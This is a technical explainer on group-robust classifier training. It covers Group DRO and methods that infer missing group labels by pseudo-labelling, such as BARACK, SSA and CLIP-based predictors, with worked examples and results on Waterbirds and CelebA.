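# Propagating a few group annotations to a full training set by pseudo-labelling

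## Missing group labels and worst-group training

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. A classifier can have an excellent average score and still fail badly on some rare kind of input, and research on group robustness looks for training methods that prevent this. The best-known methods require a label for every training example showing which group it belongs to, and someone usually has to add these labels by hand. From about 2021, researchers began trying to reduce this manual work by annotating a small part of the data, training a model on that part to predict the groups of the remaining examples, and using the predictions in place of human annotations in the robust training method. Whether this works depends on how much wrong group predictions harm the robust training.

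### How a good average hides a failing group

Most papers on the subject use an image dataset named Waterbirds as their example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Species such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all others count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 5% in front of a forest. For landbirds the proportions are reversed. The background doesn't determine a bird's label, but a model that used only the background would still classify about 95% of the training images correctly.

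A *spurious attribute* is a feature that is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it, such as the background in Waterbirds images. Each combination of a class and a value of the spurious attribute is a *group*. Waterbirds has four groups of very unequal size. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two are the minority groups, in which the usual link between bird and background fails.

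The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest mean loss over all $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the true class, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far apart they are. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the terms in the sum. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ERM model's test accuracy for each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, these average 97.3%. If the model had got every waterbird on land wrong, that average would have dropped by less than one percentage point.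 Papers in the field therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, alongside the average.

Liu and colleagues had tuned their ERM model for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model that had the same 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group, although it classified every training image correctly. It had fitted the few rare birds in its training set without learning enough from them to recognise new ones.

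### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes what training minimises. It takes the mean loss within each group and minimises the largest of these means. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, write the objective in a form that makes the role of the group label plain:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{g_i = g\}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

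The label $g_i$ is the group of example $i$, $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{g_i = g\}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to $g$ and 0 otherwise. A group of 56 images now takes priority over a group of 3,498 whenever its mean loss is higher.

A maximum is awkward to optimise, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a weight $q_g$ for every group, with all the weights summing to one, and update the weights and the model in turn:

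1. Draw training examples and compute the model's loss $\ell_g$ on those from each group $g$.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one again.
3. Take a gradient step on the parameters $\theta$ that lowers the loss, scaling each example's gradient by the weight of its group.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0. With a step size of 0.5, chosen large to make the effect visible, the last group's weight rises to 0.46 after one step and the others fall to 0.18 each. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Changing the weights gradually also let them prove convergence when the loss is convex, though it is not convex for neural networks.

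Group DRO can fail to improve on ERM when the network is large enough to push its loss on every training example close to zero. The largest group loss is then also close to zero, leaving almost nothing to reduce. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Group DRO with standard settings reached the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy as ERM. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, it reached 86.7%, while ERM reached 37.8%. After searching over settings for both methods, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for Group DRO, against 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2 points on CelebA.

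All of this requires knowing $g_i$, because each image counts toward exactly one group's mean. Without $g_i$, we cannot tell which mean that is, how large $n_g$ is, or which weight should scale the image's gradient. The class only narrows the choice, since a waterbird could be in either of the two waterbird groups. At test time the classifier takes only the image, so group labels are needed only for training.

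### Pseudo-labels, and what is missing here

Machine learning has an older answer to missing labels. In semi-supervised learning a few examples have class labels and most have none, and the model's own predictions can fill the gap. Pseudo-labelling is a particular version of this idea, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, credit to a 2013 paper by Dong-Hyun Lee. The model's most probable class becomes the label outright, with no trace of how probable it was, and training uses the label only if the probability reaches a *confidence threshold* $\tau$. For a batch of $B$ unlabelled examples the loss is

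$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{\max(p_b) \ge \tau\}\, H(\hat{p}_b, p_b)$$

where $p_b$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, $\hat{p}_b$ puts all the probability on the top class, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Early in training few predictions reach the threshold, so the model starts on the examples it finds easy and takes in more as its confidence grows.

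FixMatch, the method of Sohn and colleagues, extends pseudo-labelling by taking the pseudo-label from a slightly shifted or flipped copy of an image and training the model to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy. With a confidence threshold of 0.95 and 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it classified about 95% of test images correctly. Plain pseudo-labelling with the same 250 labels got about half of them wrong.

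In group annotation, every training example already has its class label, and only the group label is missing. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) divides the data into a small annotated set of triples $(x, y, a)$, where $a$ is the spurious attribute, and a far larger unannotated set of pairs $(x, y)$. A model called the *group predictor* fills in the missing attribute. On Waterbirds, it only has to tell land backgrounds from water backgrounds, because the class, which is the other part of the group label, is already known.

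The group predictor is also only an intermediate model. Its errors do less direct damage than those in FixMatch, where a wrong pseudo-label trains the classifier on the wrong class. Here, a wrong pseudo-label puts a correctly classified bird into the wrong group's mean, and the effect is harder to reason about.

### The benchmark datasets

Six datasets recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
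|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral, contradictory | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word |
| CivilComments | toxic, non-toxic | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | groups overlap; ERM's worst group is 0.9% of the data |
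| U-MNIST | digit below 5, digit 5 or above | none (groups are the ten digits) | 43,570 | 234 images of the digit 8 |
| U-CIFAR10 | animal, vehicle | none (groups are the ten original classes) | 36,133 | 204 airplanes |

The task in MultiNLI is to say whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by adding words like "never", so negation became a shortcut to the answer. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ERM did better on the smallest group, entailed pairs with negation (80.4% correct), than on neutral pairs with negation (67.9%).

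Models trained on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, are scored on 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two classes. A comment can belong to several of these groups. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues instead trained it on four groups, defined by the class and whether the comment mentions any identity. They also note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset, which makes it a weak test of whether group labels help.

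U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 are ordinary image collections with 95% of one subclass removed: handwritten eights in U-MNIST and airplanes in U-CIFAR10. They have no shortcut feature, so the group is hard only because it is rare. ERM does better on the worst group here than on datasets with a shortcut. Sohoni and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 93.4% on U-MNIST and 88.4% on U-CIFAR10, which leaves less room for a robust method to improve.

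All these benchmarks have true group labels, which experimenters hide from the method under test. Annotating MultiNLI takes almost no work, since a search for four words (nobody, no, never, nothing) produces the labels. In the Waterbirds validation set, which is held out for choosing a model's settings, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. Nam and colleagues take their annotated set from that validation data, so it has a much larger share of waterbirds on land than the training set whose groups it helps to predict. A team that annotated a random sample of its own data would not have that advantage.

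Hidden labels make it possible to check a group predictor directly. Its *recall* on a group is the share of the group's true members that it assigns to the group. The examples it assigns to a group form a *pseudo-group*, and *precision* is the share of a pseudo-group that truly belongs there. For a rare group, the two can differ widely. Suppose a predictor recognises the background correctly 95% of the time, on land and water alike. It finds 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a recall of 95%. But it also assigns 5% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, another 53 birds, to the same pseudo-group, so precision is only 50%.

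### Rivals that only tune, and three views of an unknown group

Propagated group labels need to give better results than methods that train without group labels. JTT (Liu et al.) briefly trains an ERM model, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count several times. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which splits the training data into two parts so that the link between an ERM model's features and the class differs as much as possible between them. EIIL then uses the two parts as groups in a robust method such as Group DRO.

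Both methods use group labels, if at all, only to choose settings on a validation set, but this choice matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. With worst-group tuning, JTT closed on average 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO across four datasets. Motivated by the remaining gap, Nam and colleagues argue that a project that has to pay for some group labels anyway should use them for more than tuning.

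Researchers disagree about how to treat examples without group annotations. Sohoni and colleagues, with BARACK, and Nam and colleagues, with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), assign each such example to its most probable group and then train with Group DRO as if that label were correct. Ghosal and Li instead count an example partly toward each group, in proportion to the predicted probabilities, and cite Waterbirds images whose backgrounds contain both land and water. Sohoni and colleagues also describe a 2022 method by Lokhande and colleagues that avoids predicting missing groups for privacy reasons and minimises an upper bound on the Group DRO loss. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that this bound is too loose for the method to be as accurate as those that predict groups.

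## Predicting the missing labels from the annotated examples alone

The simplest way to fill in missing group labels is ordinary supervised learning. A team trains the group predictor only on the annotated images, then applies it once to every other image. The main reason to expect this to work, even with only a few dozen annotated images, is that a spurious attribute is usually easy to learn. A bird classifier relies on the background because backgrounds are easier to recognise than birds, so the group predictor has an easier task than the classifier.

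*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) makes this argument and tests it on CelebA, where the attribute is gender. A predictor trained with gender labels for 0.1% of the training images, about 160 faces, was right on 92.6% of the test images. Accuracy rose to 95.8% with 1% of the labels and to 98.4% with all of them, a gain of less than six points from a thousand times as many labels.

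But those accuracies are averages over all faces, and the six-point difference matters more for the precision of a rare pseudo-group such as blond men. If the error rate is the same for everyone, the 92.6% predictor puts more women than men into that group, while at 98.4% nearly four-fifths of the group would be men.

### BARACK-Base step by step

Sohoni and colleagues built a plain version of this approach, BARACK-Base, and concentrated on it because it worked well, cost little to run and was easy to analyse. It has six steps:

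1. Annotate the same number of training images in every group (8, 16, 32 or 64 in their experiments), and equally many validation images.
2. Take a network that already recognises everyday objects, a ResNet-50 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and train it on the annotated training images to predict the group. Use the Group DRO loss. (For the small digit images of U-MNIST, they trained a small network from scratch.)
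3. During this training and afterwards, add to the network's output for each group the logarithm of that group's frequency within the image's known class.
4. Keep the version of the predictor that has the best worst-group accuracy on the annotated validation images.
5. Assign each unannotated training image to its most probable group. Annotated images keep their true labels.
6. Train a new network to predict the class, using Group DRO on all the training images and choosing its settings on the same annotated validation images.

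Step 3 is the least obvious. If $o_g(x)$ is the network's output for group $g$ and $\pi_{g|y}$ is the share of annotated images of class $y$ that belong to $g$, the predicted probability becomes

$$p(g \mid x, y) = \frac{\pi_{g|y}\, e^{o_g(x)}}{\sum_{g'} \pi_{g'|y}\, e^{o_{g'}(x)}}$$

A group from the wrong class has a share of zero, so its probability is zero as well.

Suppose the network is given an image of a waterbird in a forest and outputs 2.0 for landbird on land, 0.5 for landbird on water, 1.2 for waterbird on land and 0.4 for waterbird on water. If the class label is ignored, the most probable group is landbird on land, at 53%, which is impossible because the image is labelled waterbird. Restricting the choice to the two waterbird groups gives 69% for waterbird on land, which is the correct group, and 31% for waterbird on water.

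In this example the two waterbird groups have equal shares, as in BARACK-Base, where every group contributes the same number of annotated images. The frequencies cancel out, so step 3 only excludes groups from the wrong class. In a random sample, waterbirds on land would make up only their natural 5% of the waterbirds, and the same outputs would give that group a probability of about one in ten. A network trained with those frequencies would learn somewhat different outputs, so the real effect could be smaller. Sohoni and colleagues suggest discarding annotated images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, and found that this did little harm to the final classifier.

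### Why knowing the class helps

To measure how much the class label contributes, Sohoni and colleagues reran the whole procedure without giving that label to the predictor. The final classifier's worst-group accuracy fell on all four datasets, often by 10 points or more. On most of them, the predictor's own worst-group accuracy also fell, by up to 20 points.

This makes sense for Waterbirds and CelebA. A predictor without the class has to distinguish waterbirds on land from landbirds on land, a distinction an ordinary classifier gets wrong even with thousands of training images. Given the class, it only needs to identify the background. U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 have no shared attribute of this kind, so the class only shortens the list of candidates. If a digit is below 5, five of the ten possibilities remain, and if a picture shows a vehicle, four remain.

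The U-CIFAR10 result is harder to explain. Without the class, the predictor lost only 1 to 5 points of worst-group accuracy, yet the final classifier lost 8 to 11. One possibility is that the predictor's errors were more harmful. Labelling an airplane as a ship lowers the predictor's accuracy as much as labelling it as a bird. When the class is known, a misassigned airplane can only join the automobiles, ships or trucks, so each pseudo-group contains a single class. Otherwise, airplanes can join the birds, and Group DRO then works on the mean loss of a mixture of animals and vehicles. Sohoni and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result suggests that a group predictor should not be judged by its accuracy alone.

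### How accurate and how cheap

With 32 annotated training images per group, BARACK-Base's predictor had the following recall on the group where it did worst, and the following average accuracy:

| Dataset | Recall on the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| U-MNIST | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9% | 83.5% |

On U-CIFAR10 the predictor missed almost a third of the airplanes. The argument that this is accurate enough relies on the final classifier, which on Waterbirds came within 1.3 points of Group DRO trained with every true label. Sohoni and colleagues also prove that the harm to the worst group grows at most in proportion to the predictor's error rate. They suspect that errors do less damage in practice than this bound allows, because the errors are close to random.

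Training the predictor takes little compute. With eight annotated images per group on Waterbirds, its whole training set is 32 images. Sohoni and colleagues pass these through the network 4,000 times with random crops and flips, for a total of 128,000 image passes, compared with about 1.4 million for the final classifier. They also tried a smaller network for the predictor, but a ResNet-18 did worse than the ResNet-50 on every dataset where they tried it.

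In practice, people would have to inspect many more than 32 images to obtain these annotations. Sohoni and colleagues could use the benchmark's hidden labels to draw eight waterbirds on land directly. A team without such labels would have to look through about 160 waterbirds to find eight on land, and about 160 landbirds to find eight on water. Those images are only about 7% of the training set, and the extra labels are useful too, but the validation images need the same kind of search.

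### Averaging embeddings instead of training

BARACK-Base adjusts a whole network to a handful of images. Newer encoders make this unnecessary for some attributes. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. CLIP, a widely used encoder, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to place each image close to its own text. Its embeddings describe much more than the main object, often including the background, so a very simple rule may be enough to predict the attribute from them.

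Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, use such a rule, which they call Pick-and-Predict. An expert picks 10 images from each group. With two classes, this gives $N = 20$ images for each value $s$ of the spurious attribute. The frozen encoder turns them into embeddings $z_i^{(s)}$, and their average serves as a prototype for that value:

$$\mu^{(s)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^{(s)}$$

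Every other image $x_j$, with embedding $z_j$, gets the attribute value whose prototype is most similar to it:

$$\hat{s}_j = \arg\max_s \frac{z_j^\top \mu^{(s)}}{\lVert z_j\rVert\,\lVert \mu^{(s)}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It depends only on the angle between two embeddings, not on their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. No part of this procedure needs training.

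A two-dimensional example shows why the expert picks equally from every group. Let the first coordinate be positive for water backgrounds and negative for land, and let the second be positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. Suppose also that the encoder responds twice as strongly to the bird as to the background:

| Annotated image | Embedding |
|---|---|
| waterbird on water | (1, 2) |
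| landbird on water | (1, −2) |
| waterbird on land | (−1, 2) |
| landbird on land | (−1, −2) |

The average of the two water images gives the water prototype, (1, 0), and the average of the two land images gives the land prototype, (−1, 0). The bird component cancels in both averages. A new waterbird on land, with embedding (−0.6, 1.8), has a similarity of −0.32 to the water prototype and 0.32 to the land prototype, so the rule correctly assigns it to land.

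Suppose the expert had instead picked only typical images, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The prototypes would be (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the same new image would have a similarity of 0.71 to water and −0.71 to land. The rule would label it as a waterbird on water because of the bird, and images from the rare group would be assigned to the common one. A random sample of Waterbirds would also contain mostly typical images, since 85% of the water backgrounds in its training set appear with waterbirds and 98% of the land backgrounds with landbirds.

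Unlike BARACK-Base, Pick-and-Predict chooses a new image's attribute without using its class, then combines the attribute with the class label to form the group. Both classes contribute to each prototype, which helps if water looks much the same behind a gull and a sparrow. Sharing prototypes between classes wouldn't work on U-MNIST, where the subclasses of one class have no counterpart in the other.

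Nadir and colleagues tested the rule on Waterbirds, CheXpert and ISIC 2020. They used CLIP for Waterbirds, and for the other two they used BiomedCLIP, a similar encoder for medical images. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The spurious attribute is a medical device in the X-ray, such as the chest tube that doctors use to treat the condition. ISIC 2020 contains photographs of skin lesions that may be malignant, and the spurious attribute is a ruler in the photograph.

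They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC 2020. On Waterbirds, annotating more than 10 images per group made little difference.

The ISIC result is clearly weaker, as the scores put almost one pair in five in the wrong order. One possible cause is that a ruler can take up a small part of a photograph, so an embedding of the whole image may barely encode it, but Nadir and colleagues did not investigate this. AUC measures only how well the scores rank the images, while pseudo-labelling requires a decision about each one, so a high AUC does not guarantee good recall or precision on a rare group.

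### A linear layer on frozen features

A team with more annotations can train a small model on top of the frozen encoder. Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025), in *GroupCoOp*, do this with CLIP and the annotated validation set, which they split in two. On one part they train a single linear layer to predict the spurious attribute from CLIP's image embeddings. On the other they choose a confidence threshold $\tau$. For each held-out image $i$, let $a_i$ be the true attribute, $\hat{a}_i$ the prediction and $c_i$ the probability that the layer gives to its prediction. The threshold is the value that maximises

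$$\sum_{i:\,c_i > \tau} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_i = a_i\} \;+\; \sum_{i:\,c_i \le \tau} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_i \ne a_i\}$$

which counts the correct predictions above the threshold and the wrong ones below it. A training image whose confidence exceeds $\tau$ gets the predicted attribute, and any other image gets a random one. Combining the attribute with the known class gives the pseudo-group.

The rule discards low-confidence predictions when more of them are wrong than right. Suppose that 12 of the 30 least confident held-out predictions are right and 18 are wrong. Moving the threshold above them adds 18 to the total and subtracts 12, so the rule discards them. This is sensible for an attribute with two values, because those predictions were right only 40% of the time and a random guess is right half the time. But a calibrated predictor choosing between two values is right at least half the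 time, so the rule should rarely discard much on Waterbirds or CelebA. With four values the rule can do harm, because it would replace the same predictions with guesses that are right only 25% of the time.

To compare their pseudo-groups with other labels, Kim and colleagues kept the final training method the same and changed only the source of the group labels. Their training method learns a separate text prompt for each group and classifies an image by the closest prompt. The third dataset, Living17, has 17 classes of animals with four subgroups each. The table gives the final worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder:

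| Source of the group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.1% | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Linear layer with threshold | 84.9% | 90.3% | 76.0% |
| Clustering the embeddings within each class | 65.1% | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Whether CLIP classifies the image correctly without training | 63.9% | 56.7% | 68.7% |

The linear layer came within 1.2 points of the true labels on every dataset, while the two sources that use no group annotations did much worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. This strongly supports a simple supervised predictor, but Kim and colleagues had many annotations to work with. They used a whole validation set, which for Waterbirds is the same balanced one that Nam and colleagues used.

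### Labelling from a written description

CLIP can also compare an image with a sentence, so the annotated images may not be necessary. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote a short description of each attribute value, such as a photo of a bird in a forest or on water, and gave each image the value whose description had the closest embedding. With a large CLIP model, recall on the worst group was 97.1% on CelebA, 72.0% on Waterbirds, and 85.3% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures taken indoors or outdoors.

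The written descriptions beat BARACK-Base's predictor on CelebA, where it reached 85.9% with 128 annotated training images, but fell almost 20 points short of it on Waterbirds. A smaller CLIP model gave a similar split, 95.8% on CelebA and 68.1% on Waterbirds, so encoder size does not explain the difference. Gender may be easier to specify in a few words than the backgrounds in Waterbirds, where a phrase like "on water" could also match the look of a waterbird. Annotated examples from all four groups avoid that confusion because they show water behind both kinds of bird.

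## Training the predictor on unannotated examples with confidence thresholds

The predictors described so far learn only from annotated examples, which can be scarce. If a team annotates 10% of the Waterbirds validation set and keeps half of that for tuning, it has 58 images to train the predictor on. The 4,795 images in the training set go unused until the predictor labels them. Nam and colleagues designed Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) to learn from both sets at once. Researchers still compare new methods with SSA, as in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

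### Two losses for one predictor

SSA's predictor takes an input $x$ and outputs a probability $\hat{p}(a \mid x)$ for each value $a$ of the spurious attribute. Unlike BARACK-Base's predictor, it ignores the class, which SSA adds afterwards to form the pseudo-group. The predictor has the same architecture as the final classifier, which is a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT language model for text.

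For an annotated example the loss is ordinary cross-entropy between the prediction and the true attribute:

$$\ell_{\text{sup}}(x, a) = H(a, \hat{p}(\cdot \mid x))$$

For an unannotated example it is the usual pseudo-labelling loss with a confidence threshold $\tau$, now with the most probable attribute $\hat{a}(x)$ as the pseudo-label:

$$\ell_{\text{unsup}}(x) = \mathbb{1}\{\max_a \hat{p}(a \mid x) \ge \tau\}\; H(\hat{a}(x), \hat{p}(\cdot \mid x))$$

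The total loss is the mean of $\ell_{\text{sup}}$ over the annotated examples plus the mean of $\ell_{\text{unsup}}$ over the unannotated ones. Each training step draws equal-sized batches from the two sets, so each annotated example appears much more often. One CelebA experiment used 494 annotated faces and 108,513 unannotated ones, so each annotated face appeared about 220 times as often as each unannotated one.

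The threshold comes from FixMatch, but SSA leaves out FixMatch's heavily distorted copies and trains the predictor on the same image that supplied the pseudo-label. If the predictor gives a face a 96% probability of being a man, the loss is $-\log 0.96$, or about 0.04, and training pushes the probability closer to 100%. The predicted label for that face stays the same, so any benefit must come from other faces, when features learned from clear pictures of men help the predictor classify less clear ones.

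### Self-confirmation

The weakness of this loss is that it treats a confident mistake like a confident correct prediction. Suppose the predictor gives one blond man a 96% probability of being a woman and another a 70% probability of being a man. With a threshold of 0.95, the first man enters training under the label "woman", and each step raises the predicted probability of that label. The second man, whom the predictor classifies correctly, contributes nothing. Nam and colleagues call this self-confirmation.

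Unequal group sizes make it worse. Examples from a large group supply more of the early gradient updates, so the predictor becomes confident about that group sooner. More of that group's examples then pass the threshold and supply still more updates. In CelebA, the predictor probably also uses hair colour as a clue to gender, because about 94% of the blond people are women. This is the same correlation that the final classifier is supposed to ignore.

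Nam and colleagues counted the CelebA images from each group that were used in training when they annotated 5% of the validation set. The first two columns of the table give counts by true group, and the last two by pseudo-group.

| Group | Annotated | Unannotated | Above a fixed threshold | Used with group-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 213 | 47,750 | 45,897 | 501 |
| Non-blond men | 206 | 44,617 | 43,201 | 528 |
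| Blond women | 71 | 15,240 | 15,344 | 681 |
| Blond men | 4 | 906 | 712 | 716 |

With a fixed threshold, 97% of the unannotated images passed. Among these, the predictor labelled 15,344 blond people as women, but there were only 15,240 blond women, so at least 104 of the labels were wrong and trained the predictor to classify men as women. Images pseudo-labelled as blond men made up 0.68% of those used, while the true share of blond men was 0.83%.

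### A separate threshold for each group

SSA's remedy is to make it harder for the common groups to enter training. Let $r$ be the group with the fewest annotated training examples. It keeps a fixed threshold of 0.95, the value that Sohn and colleagues used in FixMatch. Write $A_g$ for the number of annotated training examples in group $g$, and $U_g(\tau)$ for the number of unannotated examples that the predictor assigns to $g$ with a confidence of at least $\tau$. For every other group, SSA sets $\tau_g$ to the smallest value that satisfies

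$$A_g + U_g(\tau_g) \;\le\; A_r + U_r(0.95)$$

The right-hand side caps the size of every group. Lowering a group's threshold admits more examples, so the smallest permitted threshold fills the group up to the cap. The unsupervised loss then compares each example's confidence with the threshold of its pseudo-group. SSA recalculates the thresholds throughout training because the confidences keep changing.

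In the CelebA experiment, the rarest group, blond men, had 4 annotated images and 712 confidently pseudo-labelled ones, which makes the cap 716 images per group. Non-blond women already had 213 annotated images, leaving room for 503 more. SSA would add the 503 images most confidently predicted to show non-blond women, though the figure in the table is 501. The same calculation gives 510 for non-blond men and 645 for blond women, somewhat below the 528 and 681 that Nam and colleagues list.

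The reported share of blond men among the images used rose from 0.68% to 29.5%. The count of 716 blond men apparently includes the four annotated ones, while the other groups' counts seem to exclude annotated images. Including the annotated images of all four groups puts the share of blond men just under 25%, the equal share the rule aims for.

The group-wise thresholds achieve this balance by admitting far fewer unannotated images, about 2,400 (2% of the total) compared with about 105,000 under the fixed threshold. Nam and colleagues also counted the images that passed a confidence of 0.95 after training with group-wise thresholds, whether or not SSA used them. Blond men made up 0.88% of these, up from 0.68% with the fixed threshold, but they numbered 712 in both cases. Their share rose only because the predictor had become less confident about everyone else.

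Groups with equal numbers of selected examples can still have unequal influence on the predictor's training. The 500 or so non-blond women selected are the top 1% by confidence. If the predictor is 99.9% sure of one of them, the loss on her image is 0.001, compared with 0.05 for a blond man who only just reaches 0.95. The rule may therefore work mainly by making the common groups contribute very little to training, but Nam and colleagues counted images and did not measure gradients.

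Taken literally, the rule admits only "blond man" pseudo-labels early in training. Before the predictor is confident about any unannotated blond men, the cap is 4, and every other group already has more annotated images than that. Blond women can't be added until the predictor has confidently labelled about 70 images as blond men, and non-blond women can't be added until it has labelled about 210. This imbalance should push the predictor towards calling blond people men, and the recall figures below fit that pattern.

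The rule also relies on the annotated set to identify the rarest group, which could cause trouble on Waterbirds, where that set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, unlike the training set. Chance could therefore make waterbirds on water appear rarest and set a cap in the hundreds. Waterbirds on land could never reach that cap, so their threshold would fall to zero and the predictor would train on every bird assigned to that group, however low its confidence. Nam and colleagues isolated the effect of the thresholds only on CelebA, so it's unclear how much this matters.

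Nam and colleagues also tested the rule on ordinary classification, using CIFAR-10 with very unequal numbers of labelled images per class. In one version the largest class had 500 labels and the smallest had 5. FixMatch averaged 65.6% accuracy over the ten classes, and two methods for imbalanced data, DARP and CReST, reached 75.6% and 77.4%. The adaptive thresholds reached 86.1%, compared with 93.6% for training with all the true labels. However, the unlabelled images were divided equally among the classes, so a rule that admits equal numbers from each class matched the true proportions. Nam and colleagues point out that this setup violated assumptions that DARP and CReST depend on. In CelebA, blond men are less than 1% of the data, so a rule that raises their share to a quarter departs far from the true proportions.

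### Three predictors for three parts of the data

Even with balanced thresholds, an image that enters training with a wrong pseudo-label is likely to keep it. If the same predictor later assigns the final labels, it will repeat an answer that it has practised. SSA therefore never lets a predictor label its own training images:

1. Split the annotated set in half. One half trains the predictor and the other half chooses its settings.
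2. Split the unannotated set into three equal parts.
3. Train a predictor on the annotated half and two of the three parts, using the group-wise thresholds.
4. Use it to label the third part.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a new predictor for each of the other two parts.
6. Train the final classifier with Group DRO on all the pseudo-labelled images, and choose its settings on the whole annotated set.

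The ideal method would train a separate predictor for every image, using all the others, but that would take 162,770 training runs on CelebA. Splitting the data into three parts is a compromise, and Nam and colleagues think more parts might work better. The split stops an image's pseudo-label from reinforcing itself, but it doesn't remove a bias the predictor has learned from similar images. If many long-haired men are pseudo-labelled as women in the training data, the predictor will probably make the same mistake with long-haired men in the part it hasn't seen.

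SSA uses the thresholds only to choose which images help train the predictor. In step 4, the predictor labels every image, however low its confidence. A face with a 51% probability of being a man is labelled a man in the final training set, just like one with a 99% probability. Nam and colleagues chose this so that the final classifier could use the whole training set.

Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, applied the threshold after training the predictor, which, as in GroupCoOp, learned only from annotated examples. They used the threshold to choose which predictions to replace with random groups, drawn according to each group's frequency within the class. They doubted that semi-supervised methods would carry over directly, because those methods aim for accurate labels, which may not make the final classifier fair. When they tried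 UPS, a semi-supervised method that withdraws uncertain pseudo-labels, it did worse than their own approach.

### The effect on recall

To measure the effect of each part of SSA, Nam and colleagues first trained a predictor on the annotated images alone, then added pseudo-labels with a fixed threshold, and finally replaced that threshold with group-wise ones. The table gives the recall for each group on CelebA.

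| Annotations | Predictor | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of validation set | annotated images only | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| | fixed threshold | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| | group-wise thresholds | 89.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
| 5% of validation set | annotated images only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| | fixed threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
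| | group-wise thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

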